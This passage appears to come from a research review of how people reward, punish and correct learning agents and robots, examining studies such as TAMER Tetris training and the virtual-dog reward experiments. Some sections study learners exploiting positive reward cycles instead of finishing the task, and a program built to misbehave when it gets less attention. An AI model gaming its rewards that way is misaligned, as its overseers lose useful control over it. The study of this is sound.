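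The evidence that trainers' feedback depends on whether they expect progress is weaker. Peng and colleagues report an earlier finding that people give much the same feedback whether they think they are teaching a learner or only criticising a fixed performance. If that also holds for the virtual dog, the examples are the better explanation. To test this, researchers could repeat the steady condition without showing the good dog, and tell half the trainers that their dog had stopped learning.

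The dog's repetition may also have annoyed people. A longer version of the steady condition, with ten walks instead of three, could help separate these explanations. If trainers expected progress, they should eventually lower their expectations, and their feedback should move back towards zero. If they were comparing the dog with the good example, their blame should stay about the same. If they were getting annoyed, their blame should get harsher. The original experiment could already provide a hint, because the steady dog's trainers judged the same left step on all three walks, but MacGlashan and colleagues report only the third response.

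## Trainers who have only reward and punishment buttons

The virtual dog's trainers could respond only with a slider, but people with other options rarely teach through reward and punishment alone. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people could reward or punish a computer agent, demonstrate the task, teach concepts through examples or test the agent's skills. People used reward and punishment in 82% of cases, but never as the only form of teaching, and almost always after another form.

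An interface with only reward and punishment buttons rules out demonstrations and explanations. Some trainers respond by trying to give instructions with the buttons.

### Rewarding an empty bowl

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by trial and error in a world with about 10,000 possible situations. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, sent the robot back to the start.

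Trainers used the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They were told that they could give feedback but could not tell the robot, Sophie, what to do. They could also click on an object to show that their feedback was about that object, but the learning program still applied every reward to the whole situation. Each person earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could later do alone. All but one taught Sophie the task.

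If trainers were judging the robot's last action, they should have clicked on the object it had just used. Eight people did this for fewer than half of their object rewards. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had achieved nothing by leaving it there empty, so the trainer could only have meant "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 people gave such rewards.

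This is a correction given through a button meant for evaluation, and a program that treats it as evaluation can learn the wrong thing. For example, if the robot has just put the flour in the wrong place and the trainer rewards the empty bowl to draw attention to it, the program treats the reward as praise for putting down the flour.

One solution is to give trainers a separate way to make suggestions. Thomaz and Breazeal did this in a follow-up paper with the same main title, and the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, let people judge what a humanoid robot was about to do as well as what it had done, so a trainer could warn the robot before it did something dangerous.

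### Why rewards outnumber punishments

On average, 69.8% of the rewards people gave the robot Sophie were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so the robot's improvement doesn't fully explain the high average.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Punishment may also have seemed useless because the robot didn't visibly react to it right away. Using rewards as instructions may have contributed too, since a reward for an empty bowl counts as positive even if the trainer thinks the robot has done nothing right so far.

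Knox and colleagues also found more reward than punishment among people training programs to play the puzzle game Tetris. These programs could change their choices soon after a punishment, so their trainers were less likely to think punishment was useless. But many of the programs learned to play well, and trainers may have rewarded them more for that reason.

When Ho and colleagues had people judge isolated steps, the surplus of rewards disappeared and the average response was almost exactly zero. People saw each dog only once, so this fits the idea that they use rewards to encourage a learner they are working with. However, the steps covered every possible move, including many bad ones, so the dogs may also have deserved less praise.

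### Learning how the robot learns

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many people were giving close to one or more.

The proposed explanation is that trainers gradually worked out how the robot learned. It explored fairly randomly during an attempt, and the effects of earlier feedback often became visible only after it failed and returned to the start. Many trainers described the robot as learning in stages. Some said they gave more rewards once they realized that their feedback was helping, even if nothing changed immediately.

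This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group whose robot failed to improve. People may also have become quicker with the mouse, or found more to reward as the robot got better. The result shows that feedback doesn't have to decline with time, but not why it increased.

By contrast, rewards for particular objects declined over time. Many people tried them early on and later stopped, reporting that they "did not seem to be working". Clicking on an object did in fact make no difference. So trainers can abandon a signal that repeatedly fails, at least when they have another one to use. But only the signal was failing here, as the robot itself was usually making progress.

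### Teaching compared with criticising

Knox and colleagues' Tetris program used TAMER, which learns to predict how a person will judge each possible move, then picks the move it expects the person to rate highest. In Tetris, pieces fall from the top of the screen, and the player tries to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. After each move, the trainer could press one key to reward the program or another to punish it. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger, up to 4 points in either direction.

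In the first experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching the program. Another 30 thought they were criticising a recording of a program learning, although their feedback was training the program. Some researchers expected the teachers to slacken off once the program was playing reasonably well, while others expected them to pay closer attention than the critics.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their programs learned to play. Knox and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 4.67 times as likely if feedback frequency was the same in both groups as if it differed. For performance, the ratio was 4.28. This is moderate evidence that the two roles had similar effects.

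The result is mildly reassuring for studies that ask people to respond to recordings. But the experiment measured only how often people pressed two keys and what the program learned from them, so people might still word their advice differently for a recording. The supposed recording also showed a learner that could improve, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when they think no progress is possible.

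### A program that plays worse when ignored

The second experiment tested whether a learner could get more feedback by misbehaving. Knox and colleagues note that children who often misbehave get more attention from teachers, but this is a correlation. Researchers can't reasonably assign children to misbehave to test whether it causes the extra attention, but they can make a Tetris program do so.

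The program tracked how often its trainer had recently given feedback, with a heavy emphasis on the last few pieces. After each piece, it updated two numbers:

*a* = 0.2 × (old *a*) + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or + 0 if not

*b* = 0.2 × (old *b*) + 1

The frequency is *a*/*b*. For a trainer who has responded to every piece for a while, it reacts very quickly to silence.

| What the trainer does | Frequency |
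|---|---|
| Responds to every piece | 1.00 |
| Then skips one piece | 0.20 |
| Then skips another | 0.04 |
| Then responds again | 0.81 |

As the frequency fell, the program became more likely to choose a move it ranked low. It chose among the moves it ranked best, second best, a quarter of the way down, halfway down and last.

If these trainers gave more feedback, they might have been reacting to bad play in general rather than to the link between the bad moves and their own silence. Knox and colleagues therefore added a *yoked control*, in which each program was paired with one in the misbehaving group and used the feedback frequency of that program's trainer. When that trainer went quiet, the yoked program became more likely to play badly. Its own trainer also saw deliberate bad moves, but couldn't prevent them by giving more feedback.

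| Group | When the program deliberately chose poor moves | People | Successful trainers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Never | 19 | 16 |
| Reactive | More often when its own trainer went quiet | 30 | 10 |
| Yoked | More often when someone else's trainer went quiet | 30 | 10 |

Across all subjects, feedback frequency in the greedy group did not differ significantly from that in the reactive or yoked group. The greedy programs learned to play best (p = 0.015 compared with the reactive group and p = 0.024 compared with the yoked group).

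Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose programs consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, because a deliberate bad move doesn't stand out if the program's best attempts are also bad. To keep the pairs intact, they also dropped anyone whose partner had been unsuccessful, which left groups of 16, 10 and 10. Among these people, the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

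The experiment offers only weak evidence that misbehaviour gets trainers to give more feedback. There was no reliable difference in feedback among the people originally assigned to the groups, and only a weak one among a selected minority. The experiment is still usually summarised as showing the effect. Knox and colleagues encourage this reading by describing their result as "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

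The selection could even have created that difference. A reactive program played badly whenever its trainer stopped giving feedback, so people who gave little feedback may have been especially likely to fail and drop out of the analysis, leaving those who gave a lot anyway. Removing the unsuccessful trainers raised the average feedback frequency in every group, but more in the two groups with deliberate bad moves. A real effect on good trainers would produce the same pattern, so a larger experiment would have to separate the two explanations.

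Misbehaviour also didn't help the programs learn. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves mostly taught the programs to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help a program find the best ones. Alternatively, the trainers' frustration may have made their feedback worse. The researchers propose testing this by keeping each program's moves but replacing the trainer's feedback with scores from a fixed rule. If the reactive programs still learned badly, their moves would be the cause.

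The frequency measure also counts both keys together, so a trainer who switched from rewarding every move to punishing every move would have the same frequency throughout. The Tetris experiment therefore doesn't show whether bad moves changed the kind of feedback people gave. It also doesn't test how people respond to a repeated failure, because the bad moves varied. Agnew's students could only reward a declining learner or hold back, so they couldn't switch to punishment.

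### A loop that earns rewards

A learner can go wrong by misunderstanding what feedback is for, even if the amount of feedback stays the same. A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet may intend it as an *incentive*, to make the child want to earn another, or as a *message* that using the toilet was the right thing to do. Both interpretations lead to the same behaviour when the task is a single action, but they can lead to very different behaviour in a longer task.

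Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. The correct route is two squares up and then two squares right. The other four squares are a garden that the dog must avoid.

Suppose a trainer says "Good dog" (+0.5) for every correct step and "Bad dog" (−0.5) for every wrong one, and gives treats (+1) when the dog enters the house. After three correct steps, the dog is next to the house, but it turns into the garden instead of going in.

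| Step | Where the dog goes | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3. Right | To the square next to the house | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4. Down | Into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5. Down | Further through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6. Left | Out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began and has gained 1 point. Each response was a sensible judgement of the step, but together they form a *positive reward cycle*, a series of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. If the dog cares only about its total reward and has no limit on its steps, it should never enter the house, because each loop adds another point and going inside ends the day.

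An impatient dog might still go in. Reinforcement learners usually multiply each later reward by a *discount factor*, γ, for every step they have to wait. From the square next to the house, entering is worth 1 point immediately, while looping forever starts with two scoldings:

−0.5 − 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁴ + 0.5γ⁵ − 0.5γ⁶ − …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the whole series is worth about 0.95, so the dog narrowly prefers the house. If γ is 0.99, the series is worth about 16, and the dog keeps looping. TAMER avoids the problem because it considers only the judgement of the next move, which is like setting γ to 0.

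A trainer could remove the loop by rewarding the learner only when it reaches the house, or by punishing steps into the garden more severely. If each garden step brought a shock (−1), the learner would earn nothing from the loop.

A learner that treats feedback as a message doesn't need either change. Ho and colleagues built one that uses Bayes' rule to work out which action the trainer wants in each square. On the first square, the dog can go only up or right, so the learner starts by giving each direction a 50% chance of being correct. One "Good dog" for going up raises the probability of up to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. More praise makes the learner more certain, but gives it no reason to go back and collect the praise again.

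### Do people create these loops?

When people judged isolated steps, their feedback for the six steps in the table added up to +1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues found a net gain in the feedback of 36 of the 39 people. These people probably did not think two scoldings would outweigh four praises, because 35 of them said, when asked, that a dog would prefer that combination to getting nothing.

The loop also appeared when 37 people trained one improving dog. The dog took the correct route on the sixth and seventh days, then walked the loop on the eighth. Feedback over the loop totaled +0.67 on average, and the total was positive for 24 people. In the longer version, praise had faded by the time the dog walked the loop, and the average total was +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. People may also have been harsher on a good dog for going into the garden, as the earlier evidence on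 policy-dependent feedback suggests.

These results show that people don't naturally design rewards for a learner that maximizes its total reward, but they are weaker evidence that people intend rewards as messages. Someone could intend them as incentives and fail to notice the loop, a mistake that Ho and colleagues say is common even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A better test is what trainers do once a learner starts exploiting the loop.

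### When the learner keeps exploiting the rewards

Ho and colleagues ran that test three times, with 180 people each time. The first group trained dogs that took a random step 20% of the time, and the second trained dogs that never did. The third trained a virtual four-year-old called Alex to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without putting muddy feet on a white carpet. Trainers had five buttons, which for the dogs ranged from a shock to treats, and for Alex from harsh scolding to high praise. Training lasted ten "days", each ending after ten steps or when the learner reached its goal.

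In each experiment, a third of the trainers had a learner that treated feedback as messages, and the rest had one that tried to maximize its reward. Both groups taught their learners to stay on the path, but trainers of the reward-maximizing learners were much less successful at getting them to finish the task. These learners often collected rewards along the path without going in.

The task could be taught with only reward and punishment. In simulations, a fixed scheme eventually taught it to every type of learner. The scheme gave a large reward for reaching the house, punished steps backward or into the garden, and gave nothing for intermediate progress.

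Real trainers did not switch to such a scheme. The rewards they gave for the first three correct steps fell by about 0.01 to 0.03 points a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but no faster for learners that were exploiting the rewards. In the first experiment, reward-maximizing dogs that could plan ahead, and so were best at finding loops, got slightly larger rewards than those that learned by trial and error. In the second, trainers of reward-maximizing dogs gave relatively more for correct steps close to the house, perhaps to lure the dogs inside.

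This experiment comes closest of the button experiments to showing how people respond when a learner repeats the same failure without progress. It suggests that people can keep using a failing reward scheme for a long time. But the learners were not scripted, so they didn't all fail in the same way or equally often, and their failures depended partly on their trainers' rewards. The analysis also focused on rewards for correct steps, so it may have missed some trainers punishing backward steps more heavily as training went on, though any such change was not enough to solve the problem.

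The buttons also limited what a trainer could do after spotting the problem. Sophie's trainers could switch from object rewards to general ones, but the dog's trainers had no other kind of feedback. We can't tell whether people would have kept praising a dog outside the house if they could have said "go inside".

### Learners that forget quickly

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that people can change their rewards substantially during training. In the study, 791 people trained virtual dogs on a row of four squares with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door and had to learn to walk towards it from every square. To teach the dog what to do on the far squares, the trainer first had to get it to walk away from the door, then teach it to walk towards the door instead.

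Each person trained up to three dogs for 40 steps each. The ranges below cover two versions of the display, which didn't differ significantly in success.

| How the dog learned | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Considered only immediate reward (γ = 0) | 47–51% |
| Gave later rewards a little weight (γ = 0.1) | 47% |
| Gave them moderate weight (γ = 0.45) | 35–37% |
| Gave them heavy weight (γ = 0.9) | 22–25% |
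| Treated feedback as messages and added them up | 30–33% |
| Treated feedback as messages and averaged them | 26–27% |

As in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people had trouble with dogs that cared about future rewards. But they also had trouble with the dogs that treated feedback as messages, which had been the easiest to train before. So people don't always find that kind of learner easier to teach.

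The likely reason is that the dogs in the first four rows quickly forgot old feedback, giving 90% of the weight to new information each time they updated their estimate of an action. Suppose a trainer praises such a dog three times for going left, at +0.5 each time, then scolds it once at −0.5. With γ = 0, the dog's estimate for going left drops from about +0.5 to −0.4, so it is ready to try going right. A dog that adds up its messages would still have a total of +1.0 for going left, and one that averages them would have +0.25, so both would take longer to unlearn the early lesson.

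Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume that learners are predictable and that learners respond mainly to the latest feedback. That may be true, but a trainer who rewards the wrong direction too strongly at first can also correct the mistake more easily with a forgetful dog, so people may succeed with it without assuming anything about how it learns.

To check whether trainers had adapted, Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for the same step from the same square. If people had always responded to the same step in the same way, shuffling would have made no difference. But when the researchers trained 1,000 simulated dogs on each person's shuffled feedback, none learned the task. This is strong evidence that people changed their response to the same step as training went on.

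The task required these trainers to do this, and they had unusually good information, because the screen showed which direction the dog preferred on each square and what it planned to do next. Ho and colleagues' trainers could see only where their dog walked. A dog that stays outside because it earns rewards there looks much like one that hasn't understood where to go, and more praise near the door would be a reasonable response to a dog that hasn't understood.

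## Correcting a robot that makes mistakes in the kitchen

The trainers of the virtual dogs could only reward or punish, so they couldn't tell a dog to "go inside". In the salad experiment by Huang and colleagues, people could also give instructions or, in one version, write whatever they liked.

### Six videos of a robot making salad

The robot had to follow a recipe by picking up cups and pouring their contents into a mixing bowl. Each of the four cups on the table could hold a salad ingredient, dishwasher pods or nothing. Everyone watched six videos of about 20 seconds each and later rated the robot's performance in each one from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor).

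| What the robot did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Added tomatoes correctly | 1.3 |
| Added lettuce correctly | 1.8 |
| Spilled onion outside the bowl | 3.8 |
| Failed to close its gripper on the cup of tomatoes | 3.9 |
| Picked up an empty cup and poured out nothing | 4.0 |
| Poured dishwasher pods into the bowl | 4.3 |

Huang and colleagues based the robot's errors on a survey by Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, in which 173 people judged the severity of a robot's mistakes in preparing food. Huang and colleagues wanted the errors to range from mild to severe, but their participants saw a narrower range. Putting a cleaning product in a salad scored only about 0.6 points worse than spilling some onion, while the gap between the average success and the average error was about 2.5 points. The experiment is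 therefore better evidence of the effect of making an error than of the effect of the error's severity.

After each video, a message asked people to help the robot perform better. The 32 people in the forced-choice group picked from seven instructions plus "good" and "bad", while the 30 in the free-text group wrote their own feedback. Both groups marked the part of the video their feedback was about, and could give up to five pieces per video.

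The forced-choice group could use only one method for each video, so nobody could press "bad" and then add "close gripper". A trainer who wanted to do both had good reason to choose the instruction, because it already implies that something was wrong.

### Judging successes and instructing after errors

The forced-choice group mostly judged the successful videos and gave instructions after errors. The table compares feedback on errors with feedback on successes. A Bayes factor (BF) above 1 is evidence that the two differed.

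| | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Content | More instructions (p < 0.001, BF = 7,857) | Longer messages (p < 0.001, BF = 63) |
| Part of the video marked | Shorter (p < 0.001, BF > 10,000) | Shorter (p = 0.043, BF = 2.3) |
| Time spent teaching | Longer (p < 0.001, BF = 11.7) | No clear difference (p = 0.67, BF = 0.2) |

These come from Mann-Whitney U tests, which compare the ranks of two sets of responses. The last Bayes factor is below 1, so it favours, by about five to one, the idea that errors made no difference to how long people spent writing.

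In the forced-choice group, the switch to instructions may largely explain the shorter sections and longer times. "Close gripper" makes sense only at a particular moment, whereas "good" can apply to a whole video, and choosing among seven commands takes longer than choosing between two buttons. Both changes would therefore follow even if people were no more careful or concerned than before.

The free-text group provides a partial check, because its members didn't have to switch methods. They still marked shorter sections after errors, but the evidence is much weaker, partly because some of them also corrected the robot's successes. One person thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted it to pour into the centre of the bowl.

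Marking a section is also hard work. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons) compared four ways of teaching a machine in a study of 144 people. Picking out the best part of an attempt was the most mentally demanding, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the least demanding. Some of the people who were happy with the salad robot may have marked most of the video because they saw no reason to search for a particular moment.

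### Did worse errors get different feedback?

In the forced-choice group, people marked shorter sections of the videos they rated worse. The rank correlation was −0.287 (p < 0.001), so in a pair of responses with different ratings, the one to the worse-rated video has the shorter section about two-thirds of the time. People also spent slightly longer on worse-rated videos (0.141, p = 0.009). In the free-text group, neither relationship was reliable (−0.089 for section length and −0.030 for time), but people wrote slightly longer messages for worse-rated videos (0.119, p = 0.037).

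Huang and colleagues describe these as effects of severity, but they don't say whether they excluded the two successful videos from the calculation. The p-values are about the size we would expect if they included all six videos. In that case, the correlation of −0.287 could come mostly from the large gap between successes and errors, and we could learn little from it about whether a bad error gets more precise feedback than a mild one. Repeating the calculation with only the four errors would settle this.

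The same problem affects the choice between instructing and judging, because more serious errors did not always lead to more instruction. People gave worse ratings to the videos they responded to with instructions than to the ones they judged, but the error they considered most serious led to less instruction.

### The dishwasher pods

People used the "good" and "bad" buttons more often for the dishwasher pods than for any other error. Some still gave movement instructions to direct the robot to a cup with the right ingredient. Others thought the robot didn't know that dishwasher pods are inedible. One of them, who usually preferred to give clear movement instructions, pressed "bad", explaining that this mistake was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept".

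In both the empty-cup video and the pods video, the arm moved competently but chose the wrong cup, and a command such as "move to left" could have sent it to the correct one. If people had cared only about fixing the attempt, they should have treated the two videos alike. But they gave judgments more often for the pods video, which suggests that some of them wanted to correct what the robot believed, and no movement command could do that.

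This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Huang and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between the pod error and the others. The pod error also got the worst rating, so some people may have pressed "bad" simply because it appalled them.

The missing option would matter the next day if, for example, somebody moved the pods from the third cup to the first overnight.

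- After "bad", the robot knows that something was wrong, but this could be the third cup, the way it poured or the pods. To find out that the pods were to blame, it might have to pour them from a different cup and be told "bad" again, which would ruin another salad.
- After "move to left", it might reach the lettuce today, but tomorrow the same command could lead it straight to the pods.
- After "dishwasher pods aren't food", it should avoid them wherever they are, provided that it can recognise them and understand the sentence.

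An interface without descriptive feedback also makes the trainer harder to understand. "Bad" might mean "pour more carefully" for the spilled onion and "never put that in food" for the pods, but the program records the same response for both. Huang and colleagues count the available responses to measure how much people wanted to communicate. By that measure, some trainers would appear to have had less to say about the pods than about the onion, although they may have had more to say and no button for it.

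A finer scale wouldn't necessarily help. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, by Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 36 people watched a scripted robot play a card game and scored its moves from 1 to 10. Nearly all of them gave successes full marks (an average of 9.9), but scores for failures averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Some people gave partial credit for picking cards from the correct solution, some for nearly satisfying the rules of the game, and most for both. A score of 4 therefore depends on the trainer's marking scheme as well as the robot's mistake.

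### Telling the robot what it doesn't know

One person in the free-text group wrote, "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad". Huang and colleagues cite this as feedback that only identifies an error, without saying when or how it happened or how to fix it. That seems a little harsh, because the person named the pods, which the forced-choice group couldn't mention. The comment is also descriptive feedback, since it would still be true if the pods were in another cup. However, it doesn't rule out putting them in a different salad.

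A learner also needs a way to use such a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a program that uses typed corrections to change the list of features a robot considers. For example, if someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop to the list, broadens this to distance from any electronic device, and removes an irrelevant feature such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. FLEX could similarly use the sentence about the pods to add "contains dishwasher pods" and broaden it to cleaning products in general.

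In a simulated navigation task that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best), while a program that could only add features scored 0.69. Twelve people also typed series of five corrections for a simulated robot arm, and rated FLEX significantly better than two simpler programs at understanding their intentions. Their task was easier than most trainers' because the screen showed them the desired movement next to the robot's own. FLEX also relies on a language model's common sense, which works well for dishwasher pods but poorly for unusual personal preferences.

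Huang and colleagues suggest that robots could ask for the information a trainer leaves out. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that does something similar. It looks for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations. If the arm always stays upright but passes the laptop at varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may just have been concentrating on the cup. The robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. People gave more informative new demonstrations after this explanation than without guidance.

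This works only for features already on the robot's list. If "inedible" isn't on the list, the robot can't report uncertainty about it, so the trainer would still have to bring it up.

### Encouragement after a failed grasp

When the robot failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, a few people in the free-text group tried to encourage it. One wrote, "you'll get it next time". Another said the robot had been in the right spot but needed to clamp onto the cup, then praised its later movements, even though it made them without any tomatoes.

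These people expected the learner to improve, unlike the teachers who consoled pupils for having no talent for mathematics. The second message also contained a usable correction. But a program that scores how positive a message is, like the one in the collecting game, could easily treat either message as praise for missing the cup.

Huang and colleagues compare this encouragement to positive reinforcement in schools. It may also just be politeness or a joke. Each person had seen the robot miss the cup only once, so saying "next time" was still reasonable. The four errors were different, the order of the videos varied, and the robot never learned anything, so the experiment can't show whether people would still be encouraging after the robot missed the cup a fifth time.

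### Correcting a robot arm that usually fails

Wang and colleagues had people correct a robot arm that, without correction, would put either 25% or 75% of its shapes in the right holes. In half of its planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes altogether.

They also varied how easily people could tell where the arm was going. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the arm's direction to reveal its target early, and *illegible* motion started towards the wrong target. The two success rates and three kinds of motion made six groups of ten people each.

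The experiment found no evidence that legible motion helped people correct the right attempts, although it was expected to. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Success rate did affect when people stepped in. With legible motion, people corrected the better arm with 16% of its path left, on average, but waited until the worse arm had 4% left. The figures for predictable motion were 14% and 5%. With illegible motion, the timing did not differ reliably between the two arms. Wang and colleagues conclude that people were less tolerant of small deviations by the better arm.

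That may be true, but the averages include unnecessary corrections. People interrupted 9.8% of the better arm's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the worse arm's. The better arm also made three times as many good attempts, so roughly a quarter of the corrections it received were unnecessary. People probably made many of these early, before they could see that the arm was heading for the right hole. This could make the better arm's average correction earlier, even if people were equally tolerant of both arms' real mistakes.

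The result about missed corrections has a more serious problem. People reportedly failed to correct 11.3% of the worse arm's impending failures and 2.8% of the better arm's, but these percentages don't fit the number of corrections that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

| | Worse arm | Better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts heading for failure | 1,440 | 480 |
| Attempts heading for success | 480 | 1,440 |
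| Corrections expected from the published percentages | 1,287 | 608 |
| Corrections expected if 11.3% and 2.8% are swapped | 1,409 | 567 |
| Corrections reported | 1,411 | 539 |

If people missed 11.3% of the worse arm's 1,440 failures, they corrected about 1,278 of them. If they also unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of its 480 good attempts, the total would be about 1,287, far below the reported 1,411. Swapping the two percentages gives almost exactly the reported number for the worse arm and a closer number for the better arm.

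A second check supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that, of the attempts people left alone, 4.1% were heading for failure with the worse arm and 7.1% with the better one. The published rates of missed corrections imply about 26% for the worse arm and 1% for the better one. Swapping those rates gives about 8% and 4%, close to the reported figures but with the arms reversed.

The simplest explanation is that the paper assigns some of its figures to the wrong groups. If so, people overlooked more failures by the better arm, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. Only the raw data can settle this. Until then, the result is poor evidence that trainers give a struggling learner the benefit of the doubt, or that they go easier on it in the way the advantage formula predicts. The finding about unnecessary corrections is more reliable. People corrected the better arm 539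 times, but it was heading for failure only 480 times, so at least 59 of those corrections were unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues also tested the common assumption that people who push harder make more precise corrections. The correlations between effort and precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six groups. They treat these results as support for the assumption, but even the largest correlation is too weak for a robot to judge the quality of a correction by its force.

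### Several errors in a row

For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. Unlike people who have agreed to keep helping in an experiment, these users just wanted a coffee and could leave. The robot made 43 errors, such as dropping a coffee capsule or forgetting to press the button, and people visibly reacted to all but one.

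When the robot carried on after an error, people's comments often became more informative. One person said "Oh no" when it dropped a capsule, then pointed out that it couldn't brew coffee without one. This resembles a move from judgement to explanation, but the robot couldn't respond to speech, and people mostly talked to each other. Groups volunteered information about 96% of errors, while people on their own did so for 15%.

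The robot made more than one error in 13 of the 39 visits. People physically helped it in nine of these visits, for example by getting a cup for the machine. They lost interest in six, looking at their phones or walking away, and spoke about the robot more negatively in seven. Some visits involved more than one of these responses. Thirteen visits is a small sample, and the errors in a visit could be quite different from each other, but the results suggest that a trainer may take over or leave after several failures.

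In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. The robot could freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or fail to grip one. For 18 people it made the same mistake all three times, and for the other 36 it made each mistake once. Both groups saw the same number of failures at the same points in the session, so comparing them separates the effect of repetition from the effects of time and the number of failures.

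After the second failure, people who had seen two different mistakes rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same mistake twice (p < 0.05). The difference had disappeared by the third failure, and the groups never differed reliably in how much they trusted the robot. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, so this is weak evidence that varied failures look worse than repeated ones. The effect would make some sense, though, because someone who sees the same fault twice can blame it on a single cause and watch for it. Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings rather than feedback, so we don't know whether the people who saw a third failed grip would have repeated "close your gripper", explained the problem or given up.

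## What people say they would do while watching a robot learn

Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots and asked how they would teach the robots, rather than collecting ratings. A cleaning robot had to visit two patches of dirt on a grid of 64 squares and then leave by the exit without breaking any vases. A robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to a spot within a patient's reach.

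Everyone watched three clips of each robot, from the early, middle and late parts of its training. After each clip, they wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better, which produced 204 answers.

Both robots learned from a programmed reward and eventually succeeded five times in a row, so the three stages show them at different levels of performance. Neither robot stayed stuck, although an observer could see the same mistake several times within a clip.

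### One answer in four parts

Hilpert and colleagues divide teaching into *triggers*, *objectives*, *signals* and *strategies*. One person wrote, "I would encourage shorter, more precise movements", because the robot "sometimes moved dramatically horizontally". This answer contains all four parts:

- The trigger is the behaviour that makes the person want to step in, here the sudden sideways movements.
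- The objective is what the person wants to achieve, here more precision.
- The signal is the feedback itself, here a correction.
- The strategy is the general approach, here coaching the robot while it works.

A trigger can also be something the robot does well. Here, the word "sometimes" indicates that the sideways movements are an incidental failure, unlike the consistent failure of a robot that wanders aimlessly.

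Hilpert and colleagues argue that the kind of feedback should depend on what triggered it. An aimless robot seems not to have learned what the task is, so the trainer should describe the goal or demonstrate the task. A robot that attempts the right task but keeps performing it imprecisely needs evaluation or correction.

It is less clear that people behave this way. Hilpert and colleagues infer the signal from its trigger, but they don't report how often people who saw a consistent failure proposed a description or a demonstration. Their example doesn't test the idea, because the person corrected an incidental failure and the argument is that people correct a consistent pattern. The answers are public, so researchers could count how often each signal goes with each trigger.

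The questionnaire may also have encouraged people to propose descriptions. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) report the same 34 people's other answers in *Can You See How I Learn?*. After each clip, people had to describe the robot's goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning before they reached the question about teaching. Someone who has just written that a robot has no goal may well suggest "Give it a goal". Hilpert and colleagues consider people's wish to give robots knowledge an especially important finding, but a group that saw only the teaching question might have expressed that wish less often.

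The counts also depend on fine distinctions, made mainly by one investigator. For example, offering to "provide a map with dirty area and furniture" counts as sharing information, while adding a sensor that detects large objects counts as changing the robot, though either would let the robot locate the furniture. Having a second person code the answers independently would show how much the results depend on such decisions.

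### Changing the task or the robot

Some people wanted to change the robot, for example by giving it a clip-like hand to hold the medication or by rewriting its learning program. Others wanted to make the task easier by removing some of the vases or always starting the medication in the same place. Trainers in most of the experiments so far couldn't do either.

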